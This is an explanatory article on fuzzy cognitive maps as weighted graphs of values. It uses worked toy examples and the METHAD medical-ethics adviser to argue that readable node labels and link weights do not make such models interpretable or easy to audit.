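# When readable weighted graphs of values are not interpretable: fuzzy cognitive maps and the auditing of AI decisions

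## What is a weighted graph of values, and how does it turn a case into a decision?

A weighted graph of values is a network used as a decision model. Its nodes are named after considerations, such as "autonomy" or "benefit to the patient", and each link has a number for how strongly one node affects another. A user enters the facts of a case as numbers on some of the nodes, a computer passes these numbers along the links, and the numbers that reach the output nodes determine the recommendation. METHAD, an experimental adviser on medical ethics, works this way. Such a graph is attractive because a doctor or regulator can look at a link and see what it connects, whereas the parameters of a large neural network have no names.

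The oldest and best-studied graphs of this kind are fuzzy cognitive maps (FCMs), which grew out of an attempt to write down what politicians believe.

### From political beliefs to fuzzy maps

The phrase "cognitive map" goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman in 1948 (Glykas, 2010, *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*). The political scientist Robert Axelrod used it in *Structure of decision* (1976), in the sense meant here, for a diagram of a decision maker's stated beliefs about a problem. One of the book's cases was the British Eastern Committee's deliberations of 1918. Coders broke documents into simple assertions, each with a cause, an effect and a sign, and joined them into a directed graph that ran from policy options to the outcomes people valued. To check whether a politician had acted on the beliefs in the map, an analyst worked out the total effect of each option and looked for a positive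 one. If two options had positive effects, the signs alone could not rank them.

In 1986 the engineer Bart Kosko let each link carry any number from -1 to 1 instead of only a sign. His first published map came from a 1982 newspaper column by Henry Kissinger on peace in the Middle East (Osoba and Kosko, 2019, *Beyond DAGs*), and its concepts included Islamic fundamentalism, Soviet imperialism and the strength of the Lebanese government. Kosko's maps also allow loops, in which a concept affects another that affects it back. Somebody has to run a map with loops to find out where it ends up. In a foreword to Glykas's book, Kosko warned that users of large maps will probably not see the overall patterns by inspecting single links or nodes.

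### The parts and the rule

Each node in an FCM is a concept, and the number it holds at a given moment is its activation, often between 0 and 1. Each link has a weight. *A Review on Methods and Software for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Felix, Nápoles and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard interpretation of these weights. A positive weight means that a rise in the first concept produces a rise in the second, a negative weight means that it produces a fall, and the size of the number gives the intensity of the effect.

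The map runs in rounds. In each round a concept collects the activations of the concepts that feed it, multiplies each by the weight on its link, adds up the products and puts the sum through an activation function that squeezes it back into range. In the notation of *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* (2026), with the rounds counted from t to t+1, the simplest version of the rule is

a_i(t+1) = f( Σ_j a_j(t) · w_ji )

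where a_j(t) is the activation of concept j after t rounds, w_ji is the weight on the link from j to i, and the sum runs over the other concepts in the map. A common choice for f is the logistic function, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)), an S-shaped curve that gives 0.5 for an input of zero, approaches 1 for large positive inputs and approaches 0 for large negative ones.

This rule can erase the facts of the case. A concept that represents a fact about a patient usually has no incoming links, so its sum is zero, and after one round the logistic function would set it to 0.5 whatever the patient's condition. Modellers therefore clamp such a concept, which means they hold it at its given value while the rest of the map updates. Osoba and Kosko do this by adding a very large outside input to the concept's sum.

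The numbers may settle into a state that further updating leaves unchanged, called a fixed point. IEEE's overview page *Fuzzy cognitive maps* rates fixed points as the most useful result for decision support. Other maps never settle. Osoba and Kosko describe a five-concept map of dolphins and sharks in which each concept is either on or off, and the appearance of a shark starts a sequence of four states that repeats forever. Some maps with graded concepts change chaotically. The outcome depends on the weights and on the steepness of f.

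### One small map, worked by hand

A patient refuses a treatment that the doctors think would help. A toy map for the case needs three concepts: the patient's decisional capacity (C), "respect the refusal" (A) and "recommend treatment" (R). Capacity is the clamped input, set to 1 if the patient can understand and weigh the choice and to 0 if not. It feeds A with a weight of +0.8. It also feeds R with a weight of +0.4, perhaps because a capable patient can make use of a recommendation. A feeds R with a weight of -0.7, since respecting a refusal counts against pressing the treatment. The weights are made up, and f is the plain logistic function.

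A and R start at zero, and C stays clamped at 1. In the first round, A receives 0.8 × 1 and becomes f(0.8) = 0.690. R receives 0.4 from C and nothing yet from A, so it becomes f(0.4) = 0.599. In the second round, A has the same input and stays at 0.690, but it now lowers R's sum to 0.4 - 0.7 × 0.690 = -0.083, which gives R = 0.479. A third round changes nothing, so these values are a fixed point. The same steps with C at 0 give the right-hand half of the table.

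| Round | A (C = 1) | R (C = 1) | A (C = 0) | R (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.599 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.690 | 0.479 | 0.500 | 0.413 |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.479 | 0.500 | 0.413 |

These are activations, and a hospital needs a decision, so the designer has to add a rule for converting them into one. One option is to choose the concept with the higher activation. The refusal is then respected in both cases, 0.690 against 0.479 and 0.500 against 0.413, even though the second patient lacks capacity. Another option, which Felix and colleagues mention, is to divide the range of activations into intervals and assign a decision to each. If the refusal is respected only when A is above 0.6, the first patient's refusal is respected and the second's is not. The drawing of the graph, with its names and weights, is the same under both rules.

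The 0.500 is the logistic function's output for zero input, but it is also easy to misread as weak support for the refusal of a patient who lacks capacity. Felix and colleagues point out that with these standard settings an inactive concept becomes active after the first step, which in most real problems is hard to justify to the expert whose field the map is about. A designer can shift the curve so that zero input gives a low activation, but the picture of nodes and links doesn't show this choice about f either.

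### Where the weights come from

The +0.8 in the toy map is made up, but the weights in a real map come from either people or data. What a weight means depends on its source.

The older way to build a map is to ask people. Knight et al. (2014) describe participatory mapping, in which a group of stakeholders builds the map and researchers then analyse it for the beliefs it contains. Osoba and Kosko report that experts are much more likely to agree on whether a link is positive or negative than on its magnitude, and that the same expert may give different magnitudes on different days. One remedy is to collect only signs and average them over many experts. The magnitudes mattered little in at least one of their maps, a model of conflict between the United States and China, where the predictions stayed similar after they replaced the fractional weights with -1, 0 and 1. That map was drawn from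 a text, so this single result gives little reason to expect the same of a map whose fractions came from a fitting procedure.

Such procedures are now common. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* covers dozens of them, including genetic algorithms, which combine and select candidate sets of weights, and regression methods, which solve for the weights directly. Typically, the algorithm searches for weights that make the map's outputs match the known outcomes of a set of examples. Some versions penalize every link to keep the map sparse, and some regression methods produce weights outside the range from -1 to 1 that then need rescaling. One method in the review starts with weights from experts and uses a genetic algorithm to adjust them within limits.

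An expert who writes +0.8 on the link between capacity and refusal is making a claim about that link, and an interviewer can ask for the reasons. The reasons may be bad, but they concern only capacity and refusal. Training usually adjusts the weights to improve the map's output. The algorithm keeps a change to one weight if the output improves given all the other weights, so each final weight is part of a joint solution that nobody asserted link by link. The node labels stay the same as when an expert set the weights.

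It also matters whether the graph makes decisions or is only a description. Osoba and Kosko mention FCMs that govern virtual actors in a simulation, where the map's calculations determine what each actor does. Axelrod's maps were descriptive. The committee of 1918 reached its decisions by talking, and the map is a later record of what its members said. When a descriptive map stands in for another system that makes the actual decisions, it is a surrogate model. Anyone inspecting a surrogate has to check whether it matches that system before any of its weights are worth reading.

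### What "interpretable" can mean

People who work on FCMs often treat interpretability as inherent to the method. Felix and colleagues contrast FCMs with ordinary neural networks, whose hidden neurons and connections have no clear meaning for the problem, and write that the neurons and connections of an FCM "do have a precise interpretation". Whether that is right depends on which of several meanings "interpretation" has here.

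In the widely used essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes several ways a model can be interpretable. A model is simulatable if a person can work through, in reasonable time, every calculation that leads from its inputs and parameters to its output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton also lists transparency of the training algorithm, for instance a proof that it converges to a unique solution. He separates all three from post-hoc explanations, which convey something useful about a prediction without necessarily showing how the model arrived at it.

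The toy map is simulatable because the table above shows its whole computation. Models quickly lose this property as they grow. Lipton therefore denies that linear models or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a large enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

The names seem to offer decomposability, but this is the more doubtful of the two properties. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's categories, defines it more strictly as the ability to analyse components such as weights independently of one another. Lipton had already given a reason for caution with models much simpler than an FCM. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. The sign can change even though the label "vaccination"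 stays the same, because the weight describes what vaccination adds once the other inputs are accounted for.

An FCM adds rounds of updating and a curved activation function to that, and some specialists recognize that this makes the weights harder to interpret. *On the interpretability of fuzzy cognitive maps* (2023) refers to the "often-claimed intrinsic interpretability" of these models and offers a post-hoc method for computing how much each concept matters, because a concept's relevance depends on the starting values, the weights, the activation function and the update rule together. There would be little need for such a method if the weights could be read one at a time. Osoba and Kosko, who advocate FCMs, concede that "why" questions are not easy to answer with these maps, and that a user who wants to know what led to an outcome may have to try many inputs to find those that produce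 it.

### What an audit needs

A large part of what an auditor wants to know is why a system decided as it did. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards fixed in advance, and distinguishes it from auditability, the features of a system that make an audit possible. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outsiders with access to non-public information to verify what the developers of the most capable AI systems claim about safety and security, because companies should not be the ones checking their own claims. To audit a weighted graph, then, someone other than its builder must examine whether the system decides as claimed, and must be able to conclude that it does not. Readable labels may make a graph more auditable, but the audit still has to be done.

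In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) draw three conditions for an audit from aviation, which has had longer to work out what one requires: the auditors are independent and external, they follow a traceable process under a standard, and they test evidence at the same level as the fault they are looking for. They add that much of what is called AI auditing lacks this independence. The third condition matters most for weighted graphs. If a hospital claims that its adviser never presses treatment on a capable patient who refuses, the claim is about the output of the whole graph, but a negative weight on the link from "respect the refusal" to "recommend treatment" is evidence about only that link.

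The auditor's other concern is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A surrogate model clearly carries this risk, because its graph did not produce the decision. A graph that makes the decision itself can carry it too, because people explain the decision with a sentence they put together from the graph's names and signs, rather than with the calculation that ran.

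Here is such a sentence for the toy map: "Capacity strengthens respect for the refusal, and respect for the refusal counts against treatment, so the map recommends treatment less strongly when the patient has capacity." Both links exist and have the right signs, but the conclusion is false. R is 0.479 with capacity and 0.413 without it, because the direct link of +0.4 from capacity to R outweighs the route through A. A reader who also looked at the direct link would see that the two effects compete, but would have to calculate R to learn which is stronger. With three concepts, that takes a minute on a pocket calculator. A map of twenty concepts can have 380 links, and if training set the weights, there is no expert to ask what any of them was supposed to mean.

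## What can be read in a trained graph of medical ethics?

A team of ethicists and engineers at the Technical University of Munich built METHAD, the experimental adviser on medical ethics, as a pilot. It has 21 concepts and 54 links, and a training procedure set the weight on every link. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) say they chose a fuzzy cognitive map mainly because it can learn from few examples and people can read it. They describe what a reader should be able to learn from the trained weights and which error troubled them most, so we can ask whether somebody reading the weights would have found that error.

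By 2016, before METHAD, machine ethicists had designed an artificial moral agent around a rule-based kind of FCM. An older forerunner, a prototype that Anderson, Anderson and Armen described in 2006, was designed to advise staff on a single dilemma, whether to accept or challenge a mentally competent patient's refusal of a treatment that would help. Meier and colleagues wanted METHAD to handle many kinds of dilemma, but they had the most trouble with the kind the 2006 prototype addressed.

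### Twenty answers and a graph

The graph follows principlism, the approach to medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Its four principles are beneficence (promote the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (do no harm), respect for the patient's autonomy, and justice in distributing medical resources. METHAD leaves out justice because Meier and colleagues thought that programming any theory of fair distribution would build in a political position. These theories conflict, and countries base their health systems on different ones. Users have to decide separately whether a treatment costs too much.

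A doctor, ideally together with the patient, answers twenty questions about the case. Some ask about the patient's present health and what would happen without the treatment, because an extra month of life is a small gain for one patient and a large one for another. Others ask how much the treatment might add to life expectancy and quality of life, how likely each gain is, and which of the two the patient values more. The questions about harm follow the same form, with an additional one about how much risk the patient will accept. For autonomy, the doctor enters whether the patient is of age and rates the patient's decisional capacity on a four-step scale from "not capable" to "fully capable". If capacity is impaired, it also matters how well an advance directive (instructions the patient wrote earlier) fits the present decision, and how well a surrogate such as the next of kin knows the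 patient's wishes.

The graph turns all this into one number between 0 and 1, where 0 means strong opposition to the treatment and 1 means strong support. An output of 0.5 or more counts as approval. Three of the 21 nodes are the principles and one is the output, which leaves at most 17 nodes for the twenty answers. Some answers must therefore be combined or left out before the updating starts, and it is impossible to tell from the weights how this is done.

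The ethicists on the team advised on which concepts to include and which ones to link. The 54 links are a small selection from the 420 that 21 concepts allow, so the graph's structure reflects human judgement. The team left much else to the learned weights. Meier and colleagues write, for instance, that the algorithm should learn to give more weight to written instructions when these fit the decision well, and to the patient's own preferences when capacity is higher. But each weight stays the same from case to case, so no single link can express such a conditional rule. To find out whether training produced one, an inspector would have to examine several links and the activation function together, or try some cases.

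### Training on 69 cases

Meier and colleagues trained their graph on cases like those that hospital ethics committees discuss. They took the cases from published casebooks so that the habits of one hospital or country would not dominate. They decided against court judgments, which depend on legal matters as well as ethical ones, and against public surveys, which cannot convey enough detail. They labeled each case with a number for how strongly to recommend the treatment. Often the casebook suggested a solution. When it did not, the team's own ethicists judged what a committee would most likely decide. "Agreement with ethicists" therefore means agreement with the casebooks and with this team, and Meier and colleagues accept that committee decisions are not morally objective.

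They also added variations of cases in which they changed only one value. If the right answer changes when only the patient's capacity does, the algorithm has a chance to learn that capacity made the difference.

A genetic algorithm then searched for the weights. It starts with a pool of complete, random sets of weights for the graph. It scores each set by how close the graph's outputs come to the labels, combines the best sets into new ones, occasionally makes random changes, and repeats this until the results are good enough or stop improving.

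The database held only 69 cases, so the result of a single test could have depended on which cases were in it. Meier and colleagues split the cases three times, using two thirds for training and one third for testing, and kept the mix of case types the same. For each split they trained ten models, because a search that begins with random guesses can end in different places. The published scores are averages over the resulting thirty sets of weights. Each training set held about 46 cases, fewer than there are weights, so quite different sets of weights may fit those cases equally well.

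The models agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the unseen cases. The average distance between output and label was 0.11 on training cases and 0.23 on unseen cases. These two measures can rank cases differently, since an output of 0.45 against a label of 0.6 counts as disagreement, while an output of 0.55 against a label of 1.0 counts as agreement despite the larger distance.

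| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement on unseen cases | Mean error on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy, abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% | 0.25 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% | 0.22 |
| Advance directives, consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% | 0.18 |
| Request or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% | 0.32 |
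| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% | 0.17 |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% | 0.30 |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% | 0.23 |

The rows are based on very few cases. Three concern mental health, for example, so each test set contains about one of them. Meier and colleagues do not report how often a crude rule such as "always treat" would have matched the labels, so it is hard to tell how good 75% is. They call the performance promising for so small a dataset and say that refining it would take hundreds of new cases.

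### The claim about reading the weights

According to Meier and colleagues, the nodes and connections of an FCM have clear meanings, so an inspector can check whether the strength and polarity (sign) of the learned weights match what ethicists suggest. For example, decisional capacity should have a positive link to autonomy, and a loss in quality of life should have a negative link to non-maleficence.

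Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, repeats the claim when comparing METHAD with chatbots. A chatbot's stated justification may have little to do with how it reached its answer. METHAD gives no justification in words, but people can compare its weights with the intuitions of human ethicists. Meier also describes the nodes and connections as having "human-assigned interpretable meanings". This is true of the names and the choice of links, but not of the weights, which the genetic algorithm set.

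In the 2022 article, Meier and colleagues also concede that METHAD's way of reaching a decision will "inevitably be more opaque than well-conducted discussions among skilled clinical ethicists". In a discussion, a colleague can ask an ethicist why a particular patient's refusal should stand and get an answer about that patient, but nobody can get such an answer from a weight of 0.6. Meier and colleagues want people to be able to override or appeal METHAD's advice, and they plan no unsupervised use in the foreseeable future.

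Ethicists' suggestions must also be precise enough to compare with the weights. They usually are for the sign of a link but probably not for its strength, because experts who agree on the sign often disagree on the strength, as Osoba and Kosko reported. An ethics committee is unlikely to debate whether the link from beneficence to the recommendation should be 0.4 or 0.7.

Signs are therefore the easier part to check. Meier and colleagues explain that modellers can set the strength and sign of each link by hand or learn them from examples, and that they used the genetic algorithm to learn them. Training could have produced a wrong sign, so finding none would be modest evidence in the model's favour. It would be weaker evidence if the programmers had restricted the signs the algorithm could choose, but Meier and colleagues mention no such limits.

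Their article, written for the ethicists who are supposed to compare the weights with their own views, also prints no learned weights and does not report how much the weights varied across the ten models for each division of the cases. Later accounts do not supply these numbers either. The project's web page, *METHAD* (Meier, Hein and colleagues), presents the design, the scores and some example cases. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023) describes the design again without giving weights. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, which funded the work, has a page on *METHAD* that marks the project as finished and lists its outputs, which include neither code nor weights. The numbers are most likely to be in the conference paper with the technical details, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical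 Ethics* (2022), in whose abstract Hein, Meier and colleagues credit the model with "a high degree of interpretability".

### The patients who refused

METHAD's main failure concerned competent patients who refuse a highly beneficial treatment, such as the textbook case of a Jehovah's Witness who rejects a blood transfusion. Most ethicists agree that doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will die. METHAD's output for treating these patients against their will was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the label.

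The agreement score would have hidden part of this. If the label is 0, an output of 0.4 is badly wrong, but it counts as agreement because it is below the threshold of 0.5.

Meier and colleagues looked for the cause in the training cases. In many of them, treatment was strongly recommended when it was likely to prolong life, had negligible side effects and left the patient with a good quality of life. Meier later added that patients usually want such treatments, so autonomy also favoured treatment in the vast majority of training cases. There were too few refusals for the algorithm to learn that a competent patient's wishes override the benefit. The team reduced the error by adding variations in which autonomy decides the matter. In one of the published examples, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment and METHAD advises against intervening. The 92% for refusals in the table probably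 also reflects the added variations.

This account draws only on outputs and training cases. The team saw that the outputs were too high, worked out what the training cases had in common, and changed the cases. They tentatively suggest that the overriding force of autonomy was "apparently difficult for the algorithm to pick up". They do not mention looking at the weights, although in the same article they praise FCMs for letting people modify nodes and connections directly. If someone had traced the error to a particular link, the obvious repair would have been to change its weight. The team may have looked at the weights and found it easier to add cases.

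### What the weights could have revealed

An ethicist could have spotted some faults in the graph before anyone tried a refusal, such as a link from autonomy to the recommendation that had the wrong sign, or a weight close to zero in most of the models. METHAD may have had one of these faults. But it could also have made the same error with weights that no ethicist would question, as a toy graph with two links shows.

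Suppose the output "carry out the treatment" receives a link from "medical benefit" and a link with a weight of +0.8 from "the patient wants it". The output is f(5 × (s - 0.5)), where s is the weighted sum of the inputs and f is the logistic function. The formula makes the usual S-shaped curve steeper and shifts it so that zero input gives a low output. The two right-hand columns show the output for two possible weights on the benefit link. All the numbers are made up.

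| Case | Benefit | Patient wants it | Output if benefit has +0.6 | Output if benefit has +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and wanted | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Useless and unwanted | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Useful but refused | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

An ethicist who inspects the graph with +0.6 will find that both signs are right and that the patient's wish counts for more than the benefit. But the graph approves treatment against the patient's will, with an output of 0.62. With +0.3, the signs and the order of importance are the same, but the refusal stands. The graphs differ in whether benefit alone can push the sum past 0.5, the middle of the curve, and the drawing does not show the curve. Training on cases in which benefit and wish agree would do little to favour one graph over the other, since both handle those cases well.

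A careful reader who knew the curve could work out that 0.6 is too much, but only by calculating the output for a refusal, which is the same as running the case. METHAD has 54 links and several routes to its output, so the calculation would be much slower by hand than by computer.

How much an inspector could learn from the weights also depends on how much they varied between models. If ten models trained on the same cases ended up with similar weights, a fault found in one would probably be present in the others. If their weights differed widely and they all still overrated treatment, the common cause would lie in the cases, and an inspector who studied one model's links would be studying weights that the search just happened to find. The team had already trained the models, so reporting the variation would have taken little extra work.

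Meier and colleagues considered symbolic methods, in which a program follows explicit rules. One rule they give as an example is that doctors should follow the treatment preferences of a patient who is of age and fully capable. METHAD had trouble learning this rule. An ethicist checking a list of rules could notice that it was missing. In a graph, all the links from capacity through autonomy to the recommendation can be present, with the right signs, even when the model does not behave as the rule requires. Meier and colleagues decided against rules because clinical ethics is rarely a matter of true and false, and a list covering every combination of factors would be long and convoluted. They describe FCMs as a compromise between rules and neural networks, but choosing FCMs meant giving up the ability to see at a glance that a rule is missing.

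Each case also has a diagram that shows how the calculation develops from round to round. In the refusal example, the caption attributes an early spike to the enormous medical benefit, which the patient's competent refusal then outweighs. In another example, a patient with limited capacity requests a futile treatment, and according to the caption METHAD begins with the patient's wishes and takes the futility into account afterwards. Both captions describe considerations being weighed one after another. In an FCM, however, every concept updates in every round, and an influence reaches the output later if its route has more links. In the toy map of the refusing patient, for example, the direct effect of capacity on "recommend treatment" arrived a round before the indirect one. These routes are the same for every patient. The curves accurately record the calculation, but the order of deliberation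 in the captions is an interpretation that the curves alone do not support.

### The commentators

The METHAD project page lists 26 publications by other scholars that discuss it, many of them short commentaries in the journal that published the article. Few people seem to have asked about the weights. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 44 publications on such tools, most of them about METHAD or a proposed predictor of patients' preferences. It found that explicability was of less concern than the other principles, and that most of the publications did not raise it at all.

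Meier and colleagues replied in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022). In the abstract, available on PhilArchive, they sort the commentaries into concrete criticism of how they developed METHAD and the general question of whether anyone should use such systems, without a separate category for transparency.

The commentators who did take it up were less confident than METHAD's makers. In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) object mainly to METHAD's omission of justice, but they also reject the prediction that machines will one day be efficient, accurate and transparent enough to replace human ethical decisions in some settings. They have worked on software that helps committees decide who may use genetic data. It puts the terms of use into a standard machine-readable form, and they expect researchers to be able to predict when and why a committee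 will turn down a request. This is a useful standard of transparency because an outsider can test it by writing down a prediction and then submitting the request. Meier and colleagues do not report asking anyone to predict METHAD's outputs from its weights.

Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, go further and argue that programs for automated ethics consultation would in effect be black boxes, and that staff who relied on them could not explain or justify treatment decisions to patients and colleagues. Anybody can read METHAD's diagram, so "black box" is too strong a term for it, but the term fairly describes what a nurse faces when she has to tell a family why the output was 0.62.

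*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) uses METHAD as one of four case studies. Another is a detector of cardiac arrest in emergency calls that gives no explanation. Hildt finds it plausible that explainability does some good in medicine but notes that there is little empirical data on its effects. For METHAD, such data would have to include whether ethicists who see the weights can tell a sound model from a faulty one.

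Coin and Dubljević (2022) made the most specific criticism, in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, and needed only the published design to do so. They point out that METHAD's output has no neutral midpoint, which they see as a bias towards intervention. The arithmetic could add to this bias. If the output node uses the plain logistic function, a case with no net input, where there is no reason for or against the treatment, scores exactly 0.5, which METHAD's threshold counts as approval. Coin and Dubljević also object that METHAD in effect counts outcomes twice, once as benefits and once as harms, while leaving out considerations of fairness. They suspect that this also favours treatment.

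This is good evidence that a graph with named nodes can help a critic. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs of a neural network would have had a harder time noticing that two of its three principles concern outcomes. But the graph doesn't confirm the suspected bias, because training could have given both outcome principles small weights and autonomy a large one. Even the weights on the links from the principles to the recommendation would not be enough to confirm it, because the effect of a benefit on the output also depends on the links that carry it to the beneficence node and on how steep the activation function is there.

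## Why does one link's weight not show how much a concept matters?

Coin and Dubljević's suspicion about METHAD is hard to check from its weights, and the same difficulty arises in any fuzzy cognitive map. A concept affects the output along every path that connects them, but each weight describes only one link in a path. Measuring how much a concept matters requires its total influence, which is how much the output changes when the concept changes, counting every path through the graph.

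### Following a change along a path

When concept i feeds concept j, a small rise in i changes the sum entering j by the size of that rise times the link's weight. The activation function then multiplies this change by the slope of its curve at j's current point to give the change in j's activation. For the logistic function, the slope is a(1 - a), where a is j's activation. A link of +0.8 therefore passes on 20% of a small change if j is at 0.5, but only about 7% if j is at 0.9, where the curve is flatter.

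Osoba and Kosko prove that the influence of the first concept on a path on the last is the product of all the weights on the path and the slopes of all the concepts after the first. If the activation functions never decrease, no slope is negative, so the effect is positive when the path has an even number of negative links and negative when it has an odd number. If several loop-free paths connect two concepts, the influences along those paths add up.

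Osoba and Kosko also write that influence can only shrink as a path gets longer. This is true of the plain logistic function with weights between -1 and 1, because its slope never exceeds 0.25, so each step passes on at most a quarter of the change. But a curve more than four times as steep has a slope above 1 in the middle, where a step can enlarge the change.

In the toy map of the patient who refuses treatment, capacity (C) affects "recommend treatment" (R) directly, with +0.4, and through "respect the refusal" (A), with +0.8 and then -0.7. If s_A and s_R are the slopes at A and R, the total influence of C on R is

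s_R × (0.4 + 0.8 × s_A × (-0.7)) = s_R × (0.4 - 0.56 × s_A)

With the logistic function, s_A is at most 0.25, so the indirect route subtracts at most 0.14 from the direct +0.4. Capacity therefore made the recommendation stronger. Multiplying only the weights on the indirect route gives -0.56, which wrongly suggests that the indirect effect is larger than the direct one.

### The same weights with another curve

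The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is another common S-shaped activation function. Its output ranges from -1 to 1 and is 0 for an input of 0. Its slope there is 1, four times the steepest slope of the logistic function. The table shows the fixed points of the toy map under both functions, with the same weights.

| | Logistic, C = 0 | Logistic, C = 1 | Tanh, C = 0 | Tanh, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
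| A (respect the refusal) | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0 | 0.664 |
| Sum that enters R | -0.350 | -0.083 | 0 | -0.065 |
| R (recommend treatment) | 0.413 | 0.479 | 0 | -0.065 |

With tanh, capacity lowers the recommendation. The direct link adds 0.4 to R's sum under either function. But capacity raises A by 0.190 under the logistic function and by 0.664 under tanh, and the link of -0.7 from A to R turns these increases into changes of -0.133 and -0.465 in R's sum. Only the second outweighs the 0.4. An auditor who read the +0.4 as "capacity favours treatment" would be right about the logistic model but wrong about the tanh model, although both have the same drawing. In *A revised cognitive mapping methodology for modeling and simulation*, Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2024) conclude from an example about predators, prey and grass that the same network with a different activation function should count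 as a different model.

Even when the curve is known, capacity has no single direction of influence. Under tanh, the formula gives -0.16 at C = 0 and +0.087 at C = 1. As capacity rises from 0, R falls to -0.076 at a capacity of about 0.75, then rises to -0.065. If a doctor rated capacity on four evenly spaced levels, each of the first two moves up the scale would weaken the recommendation, and the last would strengthen it. R changes direction because the slope at A flattens as A approaches its ceiling, so further capacity adds less to A, while the direct link keeps adding at the same rate.

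### How one weight changes the effect of another

Because weights on a path multiply, the effect of strengthening one link depends on the links after it. A stronger link from capacity to "respect the refusal" lowers R only because the next link is negative. If the next link were zero, strengthening the first would not change R, and if it were positive, R would rise.

Weights also change one another's effects through the slopes, even when they lie on different paths. For example, we can add a fourth concept to the tanh version, a written directive in which the patient refused the treatment. It feeds A with a weight of +1, and the other weights stay the same.

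| | No capacity | Capacity | Effect of capacity on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No directive | 0 | -0.065 | -0.065 |
| Directive | -0.488 | -0.257 | +0.231 |

The directive alone raises A to 0.762, so capacity can add only 0.185 to it. That increase lowers R's sum by 0.130, but the direct link raises it by 0.4. The map's output is therefore less firmly against treatment when the patient who signed the refusal can also confirm it, which is ethically backwards. An ethicist could defend each of the four links on its own, and the fault appears only when both concepts are active.

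Nápoles and colleagues point out that the update rule multiplies a link's weight by the concept's level, not by its change. This conflicts with the usual reading of a positive weight, that a rise in one concept produces a rise in the next. In the logistic toy map without capacity, A stays at 0.5 and holds R's sum down at -0.35 in every round, although nothing is increasing. Nápoles and colleagues redefine activations as changes so that the rule matches the usual reading. This makes the reading of a single link more accurate, but the effects of different links still combine.

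### Loops and the formula for the whole map

Suppose a strong recommendation makes the staff less inclined to respect the refusal, so the map gets a link of -0.5 from R back to A. A change in A now alters R, which alters A again, and each trip around this loop multiplies the change by (-0.7) × (-0.5) = 0.35 and by the slopes of both concepts. If q is this product, the loop multiplies the original influence by 1 + q + q² + ..., which equals 1/(1 - q) when q is between -1 and 1. With the logistic function, q is at most 0.022, so the loop adds at most about 2%. With tanh near zero, q is 0.35, so the loop makes the influence about one and a half times as large. Osoba and Kosko prove theorems only for paths without loops, but they note that feedback can reverse the decay of influence even in small maps.

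A single formula covers every path and loop. At a fixed point, the activations satisfy

a = f(aW + u)

where a is the row of all activations, W is the table of weights, with senders in the rows and receivers in the columns, and u is the row of outside inputs. Change u by a small amount δu, and call the resulting change in the activations δa. The sums that enter the concepts then change by δa W + δu. Each of these changes, multiplied by the slope of its own concept, must equal the change in that concept's activation. With D as the table that has the slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere,

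δa = (δa W + δu) D

Bringing the terms with δa to one side gives δa (I - WD) = δu D, where I is the identity matrix, the table that plays the role of the number 1. Therefore

δa = δu D (I - WD)^(-1)

The entry in row i and column j of D(I - WD)^(-1) tells us how far concept j moves when someone pushes on concept i from outside. Expanding the inverse shows where the number comes from:

D(I - WD)^(-1) = D + DWD + DWDWD + ...

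The first term is the effect of the push on the concept itself. The second contains all one-link routes, the third all two-link routes, and so on, including routes that go around a loop any number of times. (For a clamped input, whose value the user sets directly, one leaves out the input's own slope at the start.) A single weight appears alone only in the second term and is multiplied by other weights in every later term.

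The sum is finite if the map returns to the fixed point after any small disturbance. For the logistic function, the sum also converges if the squared weights add up to a number whose square root is below 4. In that case, by a theorem in *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping*, the map has exactly one fixed point.

A fully connected map of 13 concepts has about 108 million loop-free routes from one given concept to another, but a computer can find the total effect without listing them, by solving 13 linear equations. This result holds only for small changes around one fixed point. For a change as large as losing capacity altogether, the auditor should run the map with and without the change and compare the outputs, because the effect can change direction partway through, as it did under tanh.

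### Scores that summarize the graph

The simplest alternative to reading individual weights is to count a concept's links or add up their strengths. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* describes such measures as useful but partial, since they leave out the activation function and the changing activations. Counting links can't distinguish between concepts in a fully connected map, because they all have the same number of links.

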